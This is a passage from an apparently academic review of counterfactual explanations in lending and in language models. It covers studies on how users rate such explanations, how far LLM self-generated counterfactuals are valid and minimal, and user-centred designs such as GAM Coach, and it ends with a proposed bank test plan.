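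Predicting what people think of advice is also a different task from judging whether it works, and there is less evidence on it. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on the model and on settings such as whether it had access to its earlier answers. The original study may also have been in their training data. A better test would be to have models predict the results of a study before anyone runs it.

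Software engineering researchers have compared language models with people in more detail. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), models and 12 people judged 24 explanations of software failures. The models agreed well with people about causes and suggested actions, but less well about brevity, on which people also disagreed with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that comparing a model with a single combined human rating can make it look better than it is. It compared models with individual people who had rated the same material, and found that the best models from earlier studies agreed with the other raters less than a person did. CounterEval's 81% has no such comparison, so it is unclear whether a typical participant would have predicted the group's average better or worse.

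### When raters disagree

In both rating studies, people's answers to different questions were correlated. In Liedeker and colleagues' study, a single underlying dimension accounted for 74% of the variation across the five questions. In CounterEval, ratings of most qualities also largely reflected one common factor, although understandability and complexity were more separate. These results could mean that explanations have one perceived quality, which a better measure could learn to predict, but they do not establish this.

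People can each answer consistently across questions and still disagree with one another. Suppose ten people rate the explanation that a credit score of 720 would have been enough for the loan. Five have old debts they could clear, and they answer 1 to every question. The other five have no way to raise their scores, and they answer 4 to every question. Each person's answers are perfectly consistent, but the average of 2.5 doesn't reflect either group's opinion.

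Real raters disagree in similar ways. In the pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, two participants ranked five features of a loan application by how they felt about changing them. Both put the loan amount first, but one put the credit score second and the other put it last.

Differences in background explain at most some of this. In the CounterEval data, Domnich and colleagues found groups with different rating habits, and the groups differed in medical background (p = .016) and experience with machine learning (p = .030). But they tested six such characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

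A measure could instead be trained to predict one person's ratings. When Domnich, Välja and colleagues trained Llama 3 separately on four participants' answers, it predicted three participants' answers with 87% to 90% accuracy and the fourth's with 66%. They call this result tentative, and each person had to rate many explanations first, which a loan applicant is unlikely to do to receive one. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, need fewer human answers because they have language models judge how hard changes are. Their best results came from combining these judgments with the Bradley–Terry model, which can also estimate personal weights. But a language model without information about the applicant can only judge how hard a change is for people in general.

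### Whether ratings should be the target

Even if an algorithm could predict people's ratings perfectly, maximising those ratings would be a questionable goal. In the drink-driving experiment, people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, but counterfactual explanations did not make them significantly better at predicting the app's decisions. An algorithm that maximised satisfaction could favour explanations that seem informative without helping people predict decisions. Domnich and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for a model's ratings may produce explanations that suit the model more than the people who read them.

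Suppose the bank would approve the applicant at a credit score of 720 but not at 700, and its algorithm can tell her that she needed either score. She will probably find 700 more feasible and may find it just as believable, so the wrong score could get the higher predicted satisfaction. She has no access to the model, so she can't take the error into account when she rates the explanations. The bank has to check validity itself before it considers what she would prefer.

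Ratings are more useful for questions that the applicant can answer better than the bank, such as whether she could raise her score by 80 points and whether she finds the wording clear. She will find it harder to judge how well she has understood the decision. The bank would learn more about her understanding by asking her to predict its decision on another application than by asking how satisfied she is.

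## What-if explanations given by language models

The bank's model takes three numbers as input, and the difference between $8,000 and $12,000 is easy to measure. Many AI systems take text instead, such as a letter, a film review or a question to a chatbot. Their features are words, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. People can also ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, what would have changed its answer. Its reply may look just like a counterfactual explanation from a search algorithm, even if nobody has checked that it is true.

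### When the features are words

Suppose the applicant writes to the bank, "I can afford the repayments." A common measure of the distance between two texts is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer text. Replacing "can" with "cannot" reverses the meaning but changes only one word in five, so the distance is 0.2. Rewriting the sentence as "The monthly instalments are within my means" keeps the meaning but gives the maximum distance, 1. Researchers therefore also compare meanings, by converting each text into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. Some check fluency too, because odd English, rather than the intended change, may alter a model's output.

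An edit that changes the model's answer can also change the correct answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review that calls a film dull and predictable. Changing those words to "engaging" and "enjoyable" changes the model's label from negative to positive, but the correct label changes too. The user learns that the model can tell praise from criticism, but not whether irrelevant details also affect its label.

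An edit that doesn't change the correct answer can show what misled a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a short program that returns a random whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses. Two of the program's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. It made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the program does.

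### Edits that someone has checked

Karvonen and colleagues' system found that explanation by testing edited prompts. It runs 5 to 15 of them for each odd behaviour and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The resulting explanation is true of the model in the same way as the one about the $8,000 loan, but it describes how often the model gives an answer.

A checked edit can still be useless to a reader. In one example from *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), a Llama model continues the sentence "This is the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy that". Changing any one of five words, including "is", "the" and "of", lowers the output's score from 6 out of 100 to 0.

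A language model can also explain the decisions of a separate text classifier by writing edits that the classifier then checks. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents a method for this called iFlip. The language model edits the text, and the classifier labels the result. If the label isn't the desired one, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most, or written criticism. The process stops as soon as the classifier gives the desired label, because further editing sometimes undoes a success.

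The table compares iFlip, which here uses written criticism, with a method that prompts the model once for an edit. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits for both. Each cell gives the share of edits that changed the label, then how similar in meaning they were to the original, with 1 as the highest score.

| Task | One attempt | iFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 92.4%, 0.87 | 99.6%, 0.90 |
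| News: which of four topics | 41.6%, 0.71 | 90.0%, 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, editing the first | 40.2%, 0.90 | 56.6%, 0.82 |
| The same, editing the second | 53.4%, 0.93 | 68.0%, 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over all their comparisons, iFlip raised validity by 78.8% and lowered similarity by only 4.95%, but for news, similarity fell by a quarter in this comparison. Much of the gain seems to come from checking and retrying, not from the feedback. With a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, one attempt changed the news topic in 30.8% of cases, while repeated attempts changed it in 74.2% without feedback and 73.5% with written criticism.

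Raters preferred iFlip's explanations, but the study had only three raters and ten news items. On a six-point scale, iFlip averaged 5.13 for overall satisfaction and the single attempt averaged 2.93. iFlip also scored higher for completeness (5.10 against 3.27) and feasibility (4.83 against 3.40). According to Wang and colleagues, the weaker methods often changed only some of the mentions of a name, which left the topic unchanged. The ratings may therefore mainly reflect whether the edits changed the topic. The raters were not asked to predict what the classifier would do with another article.

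### Checking a model's statement about itself

When a language model explains its own decision with a counterfactual, no built-in step checks that the edit would change the decision. The model usually writes the explanation without running the edited case.

Suppose a lender gives a language model this prompt: "An applicant earns $3,000 a month, has a credit score of 640 and wants to borrow $12,000. Should we approve the loan? Answer yes or no." The model answers no. Asked what loan it would have approved, it names an amount. The lender can check the statement as follows:

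1. Open a new conversation and submit the same prompt with the new amount, leaving every other word alone. If the answer is now yes, the statement is valid.
2. Submit the prompt with amounts between the new one and $12,000. If the model approves any of them, a smaller edit would have been enough, so the statement is not minimal.
3. Try small changes to the income and credit score too, since one of them may be closer by the chosen distance measure.
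4. Repeat each prompt several times if the model's answers vary.

If the model happens to decide by the bank's formula, it will approve up to $8,000. Three replies then give three different results:

| Model's statement | Answer to the edited prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have approved $2,000" | Yes | Valid, but $6,000 lower than necessary |
| "I would have approved $8,000" | Yes | Valid, and the smallest cut that works |
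| "I would have approved $11,000" | No | Not valid |

The first statement is true but could lead the applicant to give up $6,000 she could have borrowed. If she followed the third, she would be refused again. The lender could also skip the model's statement and find the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible amounts. Seven prompts would narrow the limit down to within $100, provided the model never refuses a smaller loan than one it approves.

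A letter has no such range to halve. If a smaller edit also changes the decision, the explanation isn't minimal. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the explanation is minimal, because there are always other ways to reword a letter.

The new conversation in step 1 is important because a model may respond differently when it can see the earlier exchange. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested models with and without that exchange in view. One task was to predict from a description whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Llama 3.3 70B gave the answer it had aimed for in 67% of its edited cases without the earlier exchange, and in 99% when it could see its first answer and the request for a counterfactual. On a set of decisions that included loans, the same measure fell from 90% without the exchange to 77% with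 it. A user who checks a statement by asking a follow-up question in the same chat may therefore get a misleading result in either direction.

### True but distant, or close but false

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both validity and minimality. They used descriptions with only two to four features, such as a person's age and education, so that they could ask seven models for a decision on every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 for each of three tasks. They then knew exactly where each model's decisions changed and could compare every self-generated counterfactual with the closest one that worked.

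When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid ones, but with much larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time. On a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data, however, its changes were larger than necessary by 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would have made it value a house at over $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the data in 46% of cases. That house had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, so a seller would learn almost nothing about how small a change would have been enough.

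When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly suggested changes too small to alter the decision. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were now close to the minimum, but no model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Poor arithmetic can't account for all of this, since o3 always picked the closest of four alternatives when given the distance formula. Random variation in the decisions doesn't explain it either, at least for Llama 3.3, because 91% of its invalid counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. A better clue is that in 30 samples of its written reasoning, another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, compared distances correctly but treated the decision as some other system's and never tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21%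 to 23%.

Results on text look more encouraging. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On both tasks, about 94% of the edits made by the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) changed that model's own answer. For the smallest Llama model, the figure was 3% on the reviews and 22% on the sentence pairs. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

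These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. A model can succeed at their review task by replacing criticism with praise, much as o3 succeeded by naming the largest house. Success also depends on the task. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked seven models to rewrite a maths problem so that their answer would change to a given number. When the models received a plain request and couldn't see the earlier exchange, none succeeded more than 13% of the time. When they first had to identify the parts of the problem behind their answer, Mistral Small's success rate rose from 0% to over 70%, but the other six models succeeded at most 10% of the time.

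Kalyvas and colleagues also had models first list the words behind their decision, then edit only those words. This usually kept the text closer to the original, and more of the changes fell on words that human annotators had marked as relevant. They conclude that the extra step made the explanations look better but less faithful to the model. Their figures support this conclusion only for the three largest Qwen models, whose edits changed their answers less often with the extra step on both tasks. The step raised the success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

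None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026, so they don't show how often the newest models give false counterfactuals about themselves.

### Whether the model has inside knowledge

Evidence on more recent models concerns ordinary explanations, which give reasons for an answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what a model will do with a slightly different case. They express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

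gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that its own explanations contain some knowledge an outsider lacks.

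However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The observers were language models too, so the study doesn't establish how much people would have gained from the explanations.

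Other researchers have trained models to predict whether an edit would change their answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that this training worked, even on kinds of prompt it hadn't included. But a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the first model apparently wasn't using special knowledge of itself. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports evidence for a different kind of self-knowledge, in which a model's predictions follow changes in its own behaviour that its training data don't cover.

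Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations. These explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

For the refused loan, this debate matters less than it seems to, because the lender can check the model's statement by submitting the edited prompt. The applicant usually can't do this and has to decide whether to believe the statement.

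### When users take fluency for self-knowledge

When a language model explains what would have changed its decision, the explanation may be false, and users can't tell this from the wording. "I would have approved $11,000" sounds reliable because it comes from the system that made the decision. If a counterfactual has been checked, the main danger is that users infer too much from a true statement.

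Many people seem to read a chatbot's explanations as descriptions of how it reached its answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine thought its responses at least partly described this process, for example because it set out a calculation step by step. Three participants, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea, and one of them said ChatGPT was just trained to give answers that look like explanations.

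Kim and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions and answers from a fictional model that was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67% to 78% when the model was right, and lowered it from 22% to 17% when the model was wrong. Explanations that contradicted themselves made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but a single counterfactual can be false without contradicting itself.

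*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) came closer to testing what people learn about the model. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of a question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence grew far more than accuracy justified, though Hong and Roth describe the result as a modest improvement in understanding. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of an explanation that was persuasive but irrelevant.

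The participants in both studies read reasons for answers, not statements of what would have changed those answers. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, and Kalyvas and colleagues tested self-generated counterfactuals without users. So there is good evidence that such statements can be wrong, but only indirect evidence that people believe them. An exact figure such as $11,000 might make a statement more convincing because it sounds like a test result, but it might also make people more inclined to test the statement themselves. To find out, researchers could show people checked and unchecked counterfactuals worded the same way, then ask what the model would decide and whether they think anyone has tested the claim.

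## Designing counterfactual explanations with users

A bank that checks its counterfactuals against its model knows they are true, but it still has to decide which to show and in what form. Developers usually decide this themselves. In user-centred design, they first find out what people need the explanation for, then involve those people in choosing its content and form, and then test the result with them.

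Developers may be wrong about which constraints users want. Suppose a bank's developers assume that borrowing less is easy for everyone and set the algorithm to favor plans that reduce the loan amount. In *GAM COACH*, Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to mark how hard each feature would be for them to change. Of the plans people chose, six came from settings that made the loan amount "very easy" to change and nine from settings that made it "impossible". Developers who assumed either one for everyone would have been wrong about many of these people.

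### Working with cards

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, describe a procedure for designing explanations with people who have no technical knowledge of AI. They object to methods that go straight from a list of users' needs to a design, because designers may then promise something that no algorithm can deliver. Their own method starts from twelve forms of explanation that software can already produce, including feature importance, similar past cases, rules and counterfactual examples. It has three steps:

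1. Designers pick a few features that people can understand and draw each form of explanation on a card. The numbers are placeholders, so this requires no working algorithm. Some forms get several cards, such as one in words and one with a chart.
2. Users select, rank, combine and alter the cards for a particular purpose, or draw new ones, and the designers ask for their reasons. The designers turn the result into a rough prototype, show it to users and revise it, several times if necessary.
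3. Developers build a working version, using algorithms that produce the chosen forms.

Jin and colleagues tested the card method with 32 people in interviews of about an hour. Participants imagined using AI to price a house, estimate their diabetes risk, decide whether to buy a self-driving car, or study birds for an exam. After five interviews, the researchers dropped some versions of the cards that people found hard to read and marked the user's position on two of the charts.

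The explanation people wanted depended on their purpose. Those who wanted to raise the price of their house or lower their risk of diabetes found the counterfactual example the most directly helpful. One participant said it was the only card they would choose when planning renovations. For the bird exam, some people liked the counterfactual example because it showed how two species differed, but one feared it would make them remember the wrong thing. Others confused it with feature importance because both cards highlighted features. When the AI's prediction contradicted their own, many participants asked for a list of the features it had relied on, and some wanted to check whether it had all the information they had.

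The bank could learn from this that one explanation won't serve every applicant. An applicant whose income the bank has mistyped needs a card that lists the data the bank used. The counterfactual is more useful to an applicant who accepts the data and wants to know what to do next.

In 231 of 279 responses (83%), participants said their combination of cards met their purpose. They were judging mock-ups, and the researchers did not test whether participants would have understood a real decision. Many participants also assumed the cards showed what causes diabetes or high house prices, though most models capture only correlations. People can therefore help design an explanation they like and still misread it. The procedure collects users' opinions of the prototypes, so the bank would have to add a test of what users learned from them.

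### One scenario or several

Designers also have to decide how many alternatives to show. *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (Bove, 2023) compared one counterfactual example with several in a laboratory study about loan applications. Non-experts who saw several showed better objective understanding and were more satisfied. Bove also designed aids for comparing the examples, such as highlighting what was special about each one, and found them promising for improving satisfaction.

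A user who sees only one scenario may think the change it describes was necessary, and showing several can correct that mistake. An applicant who reads that a loan of $8,000, an income of $5,000 or a credit score of 720 would each have been enough for approval can see that she didn't have to borrow less. She also knows more about the model than someone who has read one scenario. Bove's result is good evidence for showing several scenarios, but we can't tell from it whether people learned from comparing them or just from having more facts.

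### Ranges, points and pictures

VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who saw ranges answered an average of 9.2 of 12 questions correctly, against 5.5 for people who saw single values. Four questions asked which of three changes was most likely to get an application approved, and another four asked people to predict the decision on a new application. The last four described an approved application and asked which feature, if it changed a little, was most likely to lead to a refusal.

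Users can often answer such questions from a range. The bank gives the applicant a range of $6,300 to $7,300 for her loan, along with narrow ranges around her present income and credit score. If she applies for $7,250 and nothing else changes, she can see that the loan is the value closest to its limit. She couldn't see this if the bank gave only the midpoint, $6,800, because she wouldn't know the limits.

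People's accounts of how they answered fit this explanation. Of the 127 people who saw ranges, 59 described checking whether an application's values fell inside them. Of the 125 who saw points, 45 judged by how close the application was to the point, which is unreliable because a nearby application may still be on the wrong side of the decision boundary. VanNostrand and colleagues acknowledge that a range includes all the information in a point and more. The results are a good reason for a bank to use ranges if it wants applicants to be able to answer these questions, but they are weaker evidence that people find ranges easier to understand than the same amount of information in another form, such as several points.

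Ranges may also cause a new misunderstanding. With the applicant's income and credit score, the bank would approve any amount up to $8,000, but the algorithm set the stated maximum lower so that she would still be approved if her income and score fell slightly. She might therefore think that the bank would refuse $7,500 because it is above the stated maximum. The bank could avoid this by adding that it might also approve some applications outside the ranges.

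The choice between numbers, sentences and simple graphics made no significant difference to understanding, but it did affect how long people took to answer the questions. They averaged 8.2 minutes with sentences and 6.0 minutes with graphics. A bank could reasonably choose the graphics to save applicants time.

The responses also showed that 69 of 252 participants were confused about why the system had chosen particular values, especially when a suggestion seemed to make no sense, such as borrowing more to get approved. A few suspected that the lender was predatory. Scores alone would not have shown these reactions. In the GAM Coach study, 7 of 41 people reported similarly odd suggestions, including a plan to increase the loan by $13.

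A counterfactual explanation may suggest that an applicant ask for a slightly larger loan because the model treats the larger loan as safer. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers examine and improve the model before they offer a tool like theirs. Developers could instead add a constraint that hides such suggestions, but the model would still treat the larger loan as safer, and applicants would lose the evidence that it does. If there is a sound reason for the pattern, the bank can explain it.

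### Letting people set the limits

GAM Coach lets loan applicants set their own constraints. It first shows five plans for getting the loan. Applicants can then rate how hard a feature is to change, from "very easy" to "impossible", set a range of acceptable values, or limit how many features a plan may change. The tool multiplies the distance for a "hard" feature by 2 and for a "very hard" one by 10, leaves out impossible ones, and produces five new plans.

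Suppose the bank's tool measures distance by dividing each change by the feature's range, and first suggests a loan of $8,000, at a distance of 0.10. If the applicant marks the loan as hard to change, the tool doubles that distance to 0.20, and raising her credit score to 720 becomes the closest single change, at 0.145. If she instead says she needs at least $10,000, the closest approved application has a loan of $10,000 and a credit score of 680 (6 − 10 + 4 = 0), at a distance of 0.12. She can get either result without knowing anything about distance measures.

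In the study, 41 people from an online work platform used the tool with a model trained on real US lending data until they found at least one plan they would accept. Thirty-three chose plans that reflected their own settings, and the other eight chose from the initial plans. They took a median of three rounds, or about 15 plans, and an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds.

This suggests that the settings were useful, but people who asked for more rounds also saw more plans. Some might have found an acceptable one just as quickly if the tool had produced ten more at random. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group. They also based the tool's design goals on published research rather than interviews with borrowers, so users had little part in deciding what kind of control GAM Coach would give them over its suggestions.

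Although the task didn't require it, 32 participants moved sliders to see how other values would affect the decision. Most of the features they tried this with (60 of 99) were not in the plan on the screen, so participants evidently had questions about the model that the suggested changes didn't answer.

Setting preferences freely also took practice. Among people who set a range of acceptable values, 88% immediately adjusted it, possibly because they were still learning how the control worked. An applicant may find it easier to answer guided questions, such as whether she would rather borrow $4,000 less or raise her credit score by 80 points. The interviews that produced personal weights for 41 people used questions like this, but each person had to answer 25. A bank could start with two or three and keep the sliders for applicants who want them.

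Wang and colleagues suggest predicting a new user's preferences from those of earlier users and starting from that prediction. This could save time for features on which people mostly agree, but it would work badly for the loan amount, on which their participants were split.

### Control or information

Two recent studies seem to have conflicting results on whether user input improves explanations. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) reports that user feedback improved performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports that user control improved neither understanding nor satisfaction and made the task more tiring.

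Suffian and colleagues adapted the Alien Zoo game. Players had to find a healthy diet for an alien on each of three planets, within a budget. The analysis covered 70 people in three groups. Two groups set how many leaves of each plant the algorithm could use, and received counterfactual suggestions within those limits when they got stuck. One group's suggestions came from DiCE and the other's from the researchers' own method, UFCE. The third group received no explanations.

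The UFCE and DiCE groups, which both received suggestions, were better at identifying which plants mattered than the group that received no explanation, and they scored more points. The UFCE group scored more than the DiCE group. These results don't show that giving input helped, because both groups that received counterfactuals also gave input. Kölmel and colleagues therefore wrongly cite the study as a comparison of counterfactuals with and without user feedback.

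The evidence on satisfaction and trust is weaker still. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system's predictions. UFCE did significantly better than the other method on four of sixteen further survey questions, including one about confidence in the suggestions, but none of these four differences would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

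Kölmel and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of control from the effect of information. They asked 64 students to work out how a model classified cases described by five features, labelled only A to E. Three of the features affected the result. For 30 minutes, participants could choose among ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. In one group, the algorithm's settings stayed fixed. In another, the computer changed them at random with each request. In the third, participants used sliders to decide which features the algorithm should prefer to change or leave alone.

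| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Objective understanding and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. People who controlled the settings were significantly more frustrated than either other group. They also found the task more demanding than people with fixed settings did, and felt they understood the algorithm less.

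With about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Based on the reported averages and their spread, letting users control the settings instead of fixing them could plausibly have changed understanding by anything from a 1.2-point drop to a 0.6-point gain. A large benefit from control is unlikely in this task, but a small one is possible.

The earlier gains may have come from extra information, since the groups that did better were given ranges rather than points, several scenarios rather than one, or suggestions rather than none. When Kölmel and colleagues gave everyone the same opportunity to request counterfactuals, the advantage disappeared.

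I think this explanation is probably right for the range study, where the additional facts answered many of the questions. The experiment by Kölmel and colleagues supports it only indirectly, because all groups could request the same information. Participants with sliders selected cases and requested counterfactuals about twice as often in total as those with fixed settings, but learned no more. So additional information doesn't always help either, perhaps because people who have already seen dozens of sets have little left to learn from another one, particularly about a model this simple.

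The sliders also had a different purpose from those in GAM Coach. Participants had no reason to prefer changing feature A to changing feature B, so they could use the sliders only to investigate the model. In GAM Coach, a loan applicant can use the sliders to rule out changes she can't make. The result is a reason to doubt that sliders will teach her how the bank decides, but it is little evidence of whether they would help her find a plan she could carry out.

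Kölmel and colleagues suggest giving people controls with sensible default settings and a brief note on what each adjustment would help them learn. For the loan, one control could be a button labelled "I can't borrow less", which is easier to use than a weight from −5 to +5.

### A test plan for the loan explanation

The bank could combine these methods in its own study. It should first decide what the explanation is for. Suppose it wants applicants to find errors in their data, understand roughly what the decision depended on, and choose a realistic next step. The bank would then need to test for each purpose separately, since an explanation may serve one and fail another.

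Participants in the card sessions and the experiment should be people who were recently refused by a lender or are about to apply to one. In the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, all the participants were students of technical or engineering subjects, about half of them in computer science. One participant in the GAM Coach study didn't understand "credit utilization" even after reading the tool's definition. The bank should therefore include people who are uncomfortable with numbers and financial terms. These people can use the cards to choose the wording and layout before developers build anything.

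**Comparison groups.** Everyone should see the data the bank used and the main reasons for its decision, since applicants may have a legal right to an explanation. The bank can then randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | What people see in addition |
|---|---|
| Reasons only | Nothing |
| One scenario | The bank would have approved $8,000 |
| Tool | Controls for ruling out changes and requesting more scenarios |
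| Replay | The scenarios that one person in the tool group saw, in the same order, without the controls |

Comparing "one scenario" with "reasons only" tests whether a counterfactual adds anything to a plain list of reasons, and comparing "replay" with "one scenario" tests whether more scenarios help. People in the tool and replay groups see the same scenarios, so a difference in their understanding would come from controlling the tool. When choosing a next step, the tool group also benefits from scenarios that fit their own limits, which is the main reason to offer the tool. The bank would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

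Participants should predict the bank's decisions on new applications without seeing its answers. Some applications should differ from the explained one in a single feature. For example, the bank would approve $7,500 for someone with the same income and credit score as the original applicant. Other applications should require participants to combine features. For example, the bank would refuse $10,500 to someone who earns $4,000 and has the same credit score, since 8 − 10.5 + 2 = −0.5. The bank should report results for the two kinds separately, because people may be able to apply a scenario to a similar case without learning how income and loan size trade off.

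The researchers could also test whether people can find errors. They would give some participants a fictional applicant's file with one wrong entry, along with a description of the applicant's true circumstances, and count how many notice the error before accepting a smaller loan.

**False inferences.** A separate set of questions should allow the answer "I can't tell from this explanation". For people who have seen only the $8,000 scenario and the list of reasons, the right answers would be:

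| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Would the bank have approved $8,000 if nothing else had changed? | Yes |
| Would it have approved $12,000 if nothing had changed? | No |
| Was borrowing less the only way to get approved? | Can't tell |
| Did the loan amount count more than the credit score? | Can't tell |
| Would the bank lend $8,000 to someone who earns $2,500? | Can't tell |

Someone in the tool or replay group who has read that an income of $5,000 would also have been enough should answer "no" to the third question. The researchers must therefore mark each person's answers against what that person saw. They should also include enough questions with definite answers that people can't do well by choosing "can't tell" every time.

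Participants can then rate how clear the explanation was, whether they could make the suggested change, and how demanding and frustrating the task was. They should give these ratings before they learn how well they did. If an explanation gets high ratings but leads to more false inferences, the bank should rewrite it and test it again.

An experiment with imaginary loans can't show what people will do when they are refused a real one. The bank should therefore run a second trial with applicants it has refused and contact them after six and twelve months. It should ask what they tried, what it cost them, whether they reapplied to the bank or to another lender, and whether they could afford the repayments on any loan they got.

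The suggested changes have to remain valid during this time. GAM Coach can issue a receipt that records the applicant's data, the plans she saved and a digital fingerprint of the model. The bank signs it electronically, so she can prove later what it promised her. Without such a commitment, a change in the bank's model might be recorded in the trial as a failure of the explanation.

The results should include everyone the bank assigned to a group, even those who never reapplied. If the bank counted only those who reapplied, an explanation that discouraged all but the strongest applicants could appear to have the highest success rate.
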